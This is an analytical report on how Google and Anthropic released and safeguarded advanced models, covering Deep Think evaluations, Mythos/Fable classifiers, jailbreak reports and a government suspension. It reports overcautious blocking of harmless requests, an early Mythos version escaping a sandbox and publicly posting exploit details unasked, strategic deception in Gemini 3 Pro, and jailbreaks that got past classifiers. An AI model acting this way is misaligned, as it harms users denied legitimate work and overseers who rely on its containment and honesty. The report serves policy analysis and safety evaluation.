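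The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before the launch. This is Google DeepMind's internal review group, and its co-chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council also makes the laboratory's release decisions. Google released the model with these protections against weapons misuse:

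- Refusal training and filters block help that would materially assist an attack. Google can update them quickly when it discovers a new kind of misuse.
- Rate limits restrict how much a user can ask.
- An automated system reviews use after the fact and flags possible misuse. People, including weapons experts, then read the flagged prompts and answers.
- Google can disable an account once a reviewer has confirmed serious misuse.
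- Red teams keep trying to break the safeguards, both with jailbreaks that work on any question and with ones tailored to a single question.

Internal and outside experts first identified the bottlenecks in each kind of attack so that the safeguards could focus on them. Google already protected the model's weights against theft to the standard its framework recommended for this capability threshold.

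The case for these safeguards depends partly on how many questions an attacker would have to ask. Google reasoned that making such a weapon takes a long time and that substantial progress would require many exchanges with the model, each giving Google another chance to detect the attempt. Rate limits spread those exchanges over more days. This is a good argument for an attacker who needs help throughout, but it is weaker for one stuck on a single step. That weakness matters because the expert red team had found uplift in some parts of the process and not others. Google did not count the subscription price among its protections.

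### The cost in refusals

Deep Think refused more harmless requests than 2.5 Pro. Google measured this with an automated test of how well a model follows instructions while remaining safe, and Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower. Google acknowledged the problem in its launch post and the model card.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think broke Google's content rules less often in text conversations, where violations fell by 16.3 points. Violations in languages other than English changed little. Violations in answers about images rose by 2.1 points, though Google judged none of these egregious. The tone of refusals improved by 16.3 points.

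These tests covered Google's general content policies, such as those on hate speech and medical misinformation. Google did not report how much of the 9.9-point loss came from the weapons safeguards. People who paid for Deep Think to do difficult scientific work may have been affected more than the average suggests, because questions about microbiology or chemistry can resemble those the safeguards block.

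### Was the release cautious or lax?

The release was arguably cautious because Google responded to the alert by adding safeguards before any subscriber could use the model. Google also limited the release to one expensive plan with a daily cap, and could still withdraw the model if the later analysis had bad results.

Google was also more open than it had been a few months earlier. It published a 20-page model card for Deep Think on launch day, while its first card for 2.5 Pro was late and only six pages long. Kevin Bankston, who also criticised OpenAI over deep research, called the safety information in that earlier card "meager", Fortune reported.

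A critic can argue that Google released the model before it had answered the most important question. Nothing forced it to launch on 1 August, when the outside testers had delivered only interim results on weapons and hacking and were still working on deception. Google also stood to profit from the release, yet it wrote and reviewed the safety case itself and kept it private. Anthropic had shown that a developer could publish more. When it decided that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections because the model could potentially help with such weapons, it released a separate 25-page report on its safeguards and the evidence that they worked, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

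Google's tests may have understated or overstated the danger of Deep Think. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that developers often describe their biological tests too vaguely for outsiders to know what they measure. If Google's tests missed something, Deep Think may have been more dangerous than they suggested. But Epoch AI also notes that these tests arguably neglect physical bottlenecks, such as obtaining materials and doing delicate laboratory work. If good written advice doesn't help an attacker much with either, the tests overstated the danger.

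Google later completed its analysis, and in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think had not reached the capability threshold for weapons. This supports the decision to release only somewhat, because the report gives no details of the analysis and Google had changed its framework in September to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, one of the biology benchmarks, and about as well on virology. A model can therefore look safer than its predecessor partly because the developer has redefined the threshold.

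Google handled the risk cautiously, given what it knew in August 2025. It added protections in response to an uncertain result, and the model had clear weaknesses that would have hindered an inexperienced attacker. Google was less careful with the evidence. It could have waited for the outside testers to finish, or published a version of the safety case without the sensitive details, which would have meant a short delay for a small group of subscribers. A similar uncertainty arose with a stronger model in October 2026, when Google, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the thresholds for biological and cyber uplift.

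## Gemini 3 Deep Think: a release delayed for more safety tests

Google also held back the next version of Deep Think for more testing, but it published far less about the results. On 18 November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro to everyone in the Gemini app and to developers and businesses, but gave only safety testers access to the new Deep Think. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) said that Google was taking "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers" and would give the mode to AI Ultra subscribers in the coming weeks.

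According to Li's *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra*, subscribers got Deep Think on 4 December, 16 days after Gemini 3 launched, and usually waited a few minutes for an answer.

Google released a major upgrade of Deep Think to the same subscribers on 12 February 2026. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google also invited scientists, engineers and businesses to apply for early access through the API, which it had not offered for Deep Think before. A week later, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published test results for Deep Think in that model's card.

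### What Google published about the first tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports the results of the extra tests in two sentences, one on content safety and one on dangerous capabilities. Both describe the results in Deep Think mode as "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The card is dated November 2025, but Google sometimes updates its cards, and the word "original" suggests that Google added these sentences later.

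In the original assessment, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but no capability threshold. According to Google DeepMind, it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark. It completed none of Google's 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. Experts who red-teamed the model on weapons found that it gave attackers with low to medium resources minimal uplift over web searches, mostly by saving time.

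"Consistent" could mean that Deep Think scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, or only that it stayed on the same side of every threshold. The difference matters most for cyberattacks, where Gemini 3 Pro was already above the alert threshold. If Deep Think had completed three of the 13 simulated attacks, Google might still have called the results consistent, as long as its experts judged Deep Think to be below the capability threshold.

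Google did not disclose Deep Think's scores in these tests, which tests it ran or how much thinking time it allowed. It also did not report what the safety testers found, or whether their findings led to changes before the release. Hassabis and colleagues named several outside organisations that had early access to Gemini 3 or assessed it, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo, but did not say whether any of them had tested Deep Think.

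The missing results would have been especially useful for assessing deception. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. More thinking time could plausibly improve both abilities.

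Google had been more open in August, when it gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own model card. Google still deserves some credit for testing the new mode before subscribers could use it, but outsiders can't tell how thorough its testing was during the 16 days.

### The February upgrade

Google presented the February release as an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, but the upgraded version ran on a new model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February, Google said the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. Google DeepMind's web page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now uses the newer version number.

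Most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2, a prominent benchmark, came from the new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark is a set of abstract puzzles in which a model has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and the upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained and Deep Think for the other 7.5.

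On launch day, Google published benchmark scores but no safety results. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) describes Google's tests of the upgrade in reasoning, mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry, but doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the system card and wrote that it "seems nuts" if Google had not produced one. He worried that companies would learn to disclose nothing, because those that disclose risks get criticised.

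According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected an initial statement and then said that its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests, but found both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

Google published the results a week after the upgrade, in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company had run a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode.

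| Risk area | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Accurate and occasionally actionable information; below the alert threshold | Highly accurate and actionable information, but too incomplete at critical stages; below the alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not reached | No more capable than 3.1 Pro's standard mode, which had the same result as Gemini 3 Pro |
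| Manipulation | Up to 3.6 times the odds of changing people's beliefs, compared with material not involving AI; below the alert threshold | The same |
| AI research | 1.04, where 1 is a human reference solution; below the alert threshold | 1.27; below the alert threshold |
| Evading control | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Much better on three awareness challenges, inconsistent on others, similar on stealth; below the alert threshold |

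In one of the AI research tasks, the model had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. It cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution.

The model's improved situational awareness weakened part of Google's earlier argument about deception, although the model was still poor at stealth. Nothing in the test results suggests that Google should have withheld the upgrade, but Google released its most capable system a week before outsiders could see any of those results.

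### When a variant needs its own assessment

Version 3.0 of Google's framework was in force for both releases. Under it, Google assessed a new model before the first external release and reassessed a later version if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The February upgrade appears to qualify, since it scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Google's reported position is therefore hard to reconcile with the rule. Google's best defence is that version 3.0 also allowed it to skip steps of an assessment if the previous assessment was still appropriate.

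Google published version 3.1 two months later, in April 2026, adding the second condition of its current rule, that the increase could undermine the earlier grounds for accepting the risk. Suppose a new version of a model is much better at geometry but otherwise unchanged. That improvement could be enough to require a reassessment under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 Google would also have to believe that the improvement could, for example, help an attacker do something the earlier assessment had found the model could not do.

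The new rule lets Google focus full assessments on the variants most likely to be dangerous. These assessments need a lot of work from scarce experts, and many improvements have little to do with weapons or hacking.

Google has to predict part of the assessment's result before it decides whether to run it. The framework's example of an increase that matters is a version that reaches a capability threshold its predecessor had not, and Google can't be sure that has happened without testing for it. The short tests it may run first could miss what experts would find. The weapons alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, came largely from expert estimates.

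For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran the full weapons tests on an earlier, similar version and applied the results to the final version after checking that it was not materially more capable. As a precaution, it also ran a limited set of weapons tests on the final version. Reusing results is reasonable when two versions are nearly the same, but it would not have suited the February upgrade.

A research mode may also not trigger the safety tests that normally follow a new round of training, because Google can give a model more thinking time without retraining it. The Gemini 3 Pro card describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving when the model runs. Google tested the setting in 2025 anyway, but neither version of the framework clearly requires a developer to treat a large increase in thinking time as a new version of the model.

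### How thinking time affects a test

The capability of a model that can think for longer depends on how much computing power it is given. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, report that Deep Think's mathematics scores rose as Google gave it more computing power, reaching as much as 90%. If a developer tests such a model with little computing power, the results can understate what a user with more could do.

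Google first promised to test with extra computing power in version 3.1 of the framework. The equivalent passage in version 3.0 mentions supporting software and "other augmentations", but not computing power.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics of the February release had missed this larger problem. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brown pointed out that developers wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra thinking time made such a difference. He also argued that anyone could already exceed Deep Think's abilities by building a system that used even more computing. He proposed that developers measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and very good supporting software. If they had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety.

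Mowshowitz replied before he knew that the upgrade used a new model. He argued that if outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of system when it first released the model. If they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that it is hard to work out how to spend $1,000 well on a single question, so a product that does this for the user makes an attacker's job easier.

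Mowshowitz's argument is persuasive. Google can choose when to test the extra computing, but it has no good reason to skip the test. The argument also applies to OpenAI's release of o3-pro.

A more capable mode also costs more, so it is not always more useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker can try repeatedly and tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. A mode that costs ten times as much per attempt therefore lowers this average only if it is more than ten times as likely to succeed.

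If the standard mode succeeds 20% of the time, the expensive mode can never be worth the price, because even a 100% success rate would be only five times as high. But on a very hard task, where the standard mode succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the expensive mode once in 20, the expensive mode costs one-fifth as much per success. If the standard mode never succeeds, an attacker may be willing to pay almost anything for a mode that does.

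The calculation also assumes that failures are easy to recognise. This is often true in hacking, where an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't, but much less so in biology, where a person might need weeks of laboratory work to discover a mistake in the model's instructions. That person has more reason to pay for one good answer than for 50 cheap ones.

Google's cyber tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro covered both cost and maximum ability, and Deep Think had no advantage on either. This is good evidence that Deep Think added little cyber risk at the time, though Google did not publish the scores or the amount of computing it used. High cost also limits misuse only temporarily. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, described the February upgrade as 82% cheaper per task, presumably compared with the previous Deep Think.

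For the other four risk areas, Google published results only in Deep Think mode, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement in AI research, for example, came from the extra thinking and how much from the new model. But testing the strongest mode is efficient, because if it stays below an alert threshold, weaker modes of the same model probably do too. The cyber results show that the mode using the most compute isn't always the strongest, so a developer should test more than one mode when a model is close to a threshold.

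### One safety report per model family

In April 2025, just after Google published its short, late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kevin Bankston warned that the company might stop reporting on some variants. A Google spokesperson said that a more complete safety report would follow "once per model family", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its transparency commitments "inaccurate".

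Bankston thought the policy might mean Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those specialised for coding or cybersecurity. He believed this could be dangerous because a fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original. Google has since released a cybersecurity version, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

His warning has proved partly right. Google still publishes cards for many variants, but they often refer readers to an older document for the details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its approach to safety evaluation. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers to the November report on Gemini 3 Pro for more about its dangerous-capability tests. That report explains the methods, but it came out three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't contain the newer model's results.

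One report per model family is reasonable if the methods stay the same and the variants differ little, but in February Deep Think differed too much from the other variants. Google could have kept the shared report and added Deep Think's scores on each dangerous-capability test, the computing budget and the outside testers' main findings. It had published most of this information for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day it released that model.

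## Anthropic's Mythos and Fable: one model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, whereas OpenAI's Pro models and Google's Deep Think differ from related models largely in how much thinking they do before answering. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos answers many of those requests, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations it has vetted.

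Anthropic introduced Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Two months earlier, it had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic saw early in training that the model would probably be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that staff spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage internal systems before allowing wide internal use. The company had never taken this precaution before. Internal use began on 24 February.

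In the weeks before the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's own developers don't know about. The model found some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human guidance, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Developers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

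Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at developing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system, as one of the main reasons for the limited release. The model could turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

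One of Anthropic's tests used Firefox 147, an older version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, had exploited those flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. For the new test, Anthropic gave each model 50 kinds of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine and five attempts starting from each. The model had to choose a promising flaw and use it to run its own code.

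Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Almost all of its successes relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and reran the test, and Mythos Preview still did better. It exploited four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

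On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which models look for known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, had become too easy to be informative, as Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 challenges Anthropic ran in all ten attempts.

Outside testers found clearer limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed in another simulation, of industrial control systems. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities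 and limits*.

These limits are only partly reassuring. The simulated networks contained outdated software and reused passwords because real networks often do, so a model that can beat only weak defences still has many possible targets. The tested model's results were still improving when it reached the testers' token limit.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and The Decoder put the total at about 50. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

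The selection made practical sense because an organisation that maintains an operating system or a browser can fix the flaws it finds for everyone who uses the product, whereas a customer can only report them and wait for a fix.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure devices, and carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, many of which rely on volunteers and could expect many new bug reports.

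The partners publicly agreed only to share information and best practices with one another as far as they could. Anthropic made the larger commitment, to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. The Glasswing announcement lists no conditions like the background checks and usage logs that Google later required of its Fairwind partners, though Anthropic's contracts may contain them.

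Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block it. Its classifiers, small automated systems that detect certain kinds of content, looked for three categories of request:

- Prohibited uses, such as developing a computer worm, have very few legitimate purposes.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit, have some legitimate purposes but could cause significant harm.
- Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are often legitimate.

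Penetration testers need to do much of what attackers do, so blocking these requests would have made the model less useful to the people Anthropic had chosen. For a future public model, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones. Separate classifiers for biological and chemical weapons stayed on, with exemptions only for approved users.

### A limit that Anthropic chose

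Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card.

The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, it required Anthropic to decide which package of protections, called an "AI Safety Level", each model needed for a given risk. Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but put more weight on regular reports about the overall risk from all the company's models. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version.

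Anthropic considered four risks under the policy:

- The model might help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought its safeguards made the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".
- It might help expert teams create new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic judged that this risk would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.
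- The model might itself take harmful actions. Anthropic rated this risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. An early version had escaped from a sandbox when a tester asked it to, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites.
- It might greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, but was less confident about this than for any earlier model.

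Anthropic covered cyberattacks, which were not among the four, in a separate part of the system card, and based its decision to limit access largely on the results there. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as a response to the model's striking ability in computer security.

The decision therefore went beyond Anthropic's written rules. This counts in the company's favour, since it voluntarily gave up sales of its best model. But if Anthropic had been under more commercial pressure in April, it could have released Mythos Preview widely and still complied with its policy. OpenAI's framework covers this risk more directly because it includes a threshold for cybersecurity.

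The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed the company's risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed the deadline. The dispute resembles the one over the late system card for OpenAI's deep research.

### The unauthorised users

A small group of people gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later, on 21 April. According to The Next Web, the group's members talked in a private online channel devoted to unreleased AI models and proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.

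Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* (PYMNTS) reports that the company said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic did not announce any changes.

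The group appears to have been curious rather than malicious, but the incident exposed a weakness in the limited release. Anthropic had vetted about 50 organisations, but the group got in through a supplier that was helping it run the service. They had access for two weeks, and this became public because they told a journalist. If Anthropic's monitoring had detected them earlier, the company had not shut them out.

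### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, it released a new model in what its system card calls "two configurations". It released Fable 5 for general use and gave a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, access to Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens. Its prices for Mythos Preview had been two and a half times as high.

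Separate classifiers monitor each exchange with Fable 5. If they detect a risky request or answer, they stop Fable from responding, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. The user gets a notice when this happens. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is much more useful than a refusal. Anthropic had also already judged Opus's capabilities safe to offer to the public.

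The classifiers cover three areas. In cybersecurity, they block exploits and other steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving between machines on a network. In biology and chemistry, they block most requests, including many harmless ones. The third area is distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic argued that distillation could produce a model that was nearly as capable but lacked safeguards.

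The biology restrictions were much broader than those on earlier models, which had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Anthropic explained the change with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and classifiers cannot easily distinguish the two uses.

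Anthropic also started keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, and the company can detect this only by looking at the requests together. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee read any of it.

### How often the safeguards made mistakes

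Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For example, a request to find vulnerabilities in a program could come from the program's owner or from an attacker, so Fable does not answer it. The margin also covers requests that merely resemble this one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

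The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers usually reaches only material that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin and unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks, and aimed to make the serious ones so slow and expensive that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

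In early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes sessions in which users asked for something dangerous, so it is not a false positive rate, but most of the interrupted sessions were probably harmless. For example, if one session in 1,000 were a genuine attempt at misuse, and the classifiers caught every one while triggering in 5% of sessions, 98% of the sessions they interrupted would be harmless.

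Mowshowitz accepted this drawback. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but pointed out that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the practical alternative to using Opus for 5% of requests was using it for all of them. The argument is right for the average user, but it is little consolation to a biologist, who pays Fable's higher price and often gets Opus.

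The tests for the opposite error, letting a harmful request through, gave good results:

- When Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5 without trying to evade the safeguards, the model made no progress on any of them.
- An outside partner sent harmful requests for help with attacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- Outside hackers, whom Anthropic had offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none.
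- The UK's AI Security Institute did not find one either, but made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

The last result is the most worrying, because skilled attackers would have far more time than the institute did. The results for the 30 known techniques are weaker evidence, since a developer can prepare for techniques that are already public.

Anthropic also relied more on safeguards with Fable 5 than with Mythos Preview. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to obtain access to it. Anyone could send requests to Fable 5, which was equally capable, and the classifiers were the main barrier to its most dangerous skills. To prepare for this, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch.

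Access also depended on computing capacity. Developers could use Fable 5 with no set end date, but Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity. Anthropic gave no safety reason for the change.

### The export-control order

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government, issued under its export-control powers, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

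The government's letter did not describe its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It later confirmed that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

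The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and misuse them, Fortune (2026) reported. The concern was reasonable in principle because so much depended on the classifiers. If researchers could find one gap within days of the launch, a foreign intelligence service might find a larger one and would not report it.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and revealed no capability that other models lacked. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. The company considered the behaviour routine defensive work that Fable blocked only because of the safety margin.

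Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had the better argument about this bypass on the published evidence, because an attacker gains very little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what a small, cheap model will do anyway. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government may have had evidence or worries it did not share.

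The order was also a poor fit for the problem. A bypass of Fable's safeguards mattered little for Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted. By suspending both models, the government took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. A rule based on nationality would not have stopped an American criminal either. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

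### How the models came back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government approved a partial return on 26 June, and Mythos 5 went back to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune. The less restricted model returned first, to users the government could identify. Glasswing partners in other countries waited longer.

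The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the changes to the model were modest compared with the disruption, because the technique offered attackers little, while users lost access for nearly three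 weeks and then faced more interruptions.

The episode changed Anthropic's relationship with the government more than it changed Fable. The company promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments built on earlier cooperation and on an executive order of 2 June.

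Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth measures how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how much skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
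- Discoverability measures how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. An agreed scale might therefore have led to a quick fix in June instead of a shutdown, provided the government trusted whoever did the scoring.

### Who gets which model in November 2026

Anthropic kept the pairing for version 5.1, described in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and for version 5.2, released on 9 November. On 6 October, it reorganised vetted access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three access tiers, and moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier.

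The programme covers Mythos, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and its members face fewer blocks on cyber requests. In April, Anthropic had begun by choosing organisations for a single model. By October, users could apply for a level of trust that covered all of the company's best models, including future ones.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the routes to version 5.2.

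| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any customer | Opus 4.8 answers blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests |
| Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program | Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks for security work | Fewer cyber restrictions |
| Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations that pass its checks for biology | Fewer biology restrictions |
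| Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers, including those outside the cyber programme | Scans of code for vulnerabilities, monitoring of changes and tracking of repairs |

Claude Security has Mythos look for flaws in a customer's code so that they can be repaired. Because the product limits the task instead of the user, Anthropic can offer some of the model's defensive value to companies it has not vetted for cyber work. The product is presumably harder to misuse than direct access, though an attacker could also use a list of unrepaired flaws.

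In early testing, version 5.2 of Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. If that is right, most of the requests Fable stopped blocking were harmless, and version 5.1 was stricter than it needed to be. Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit development and most biology research.

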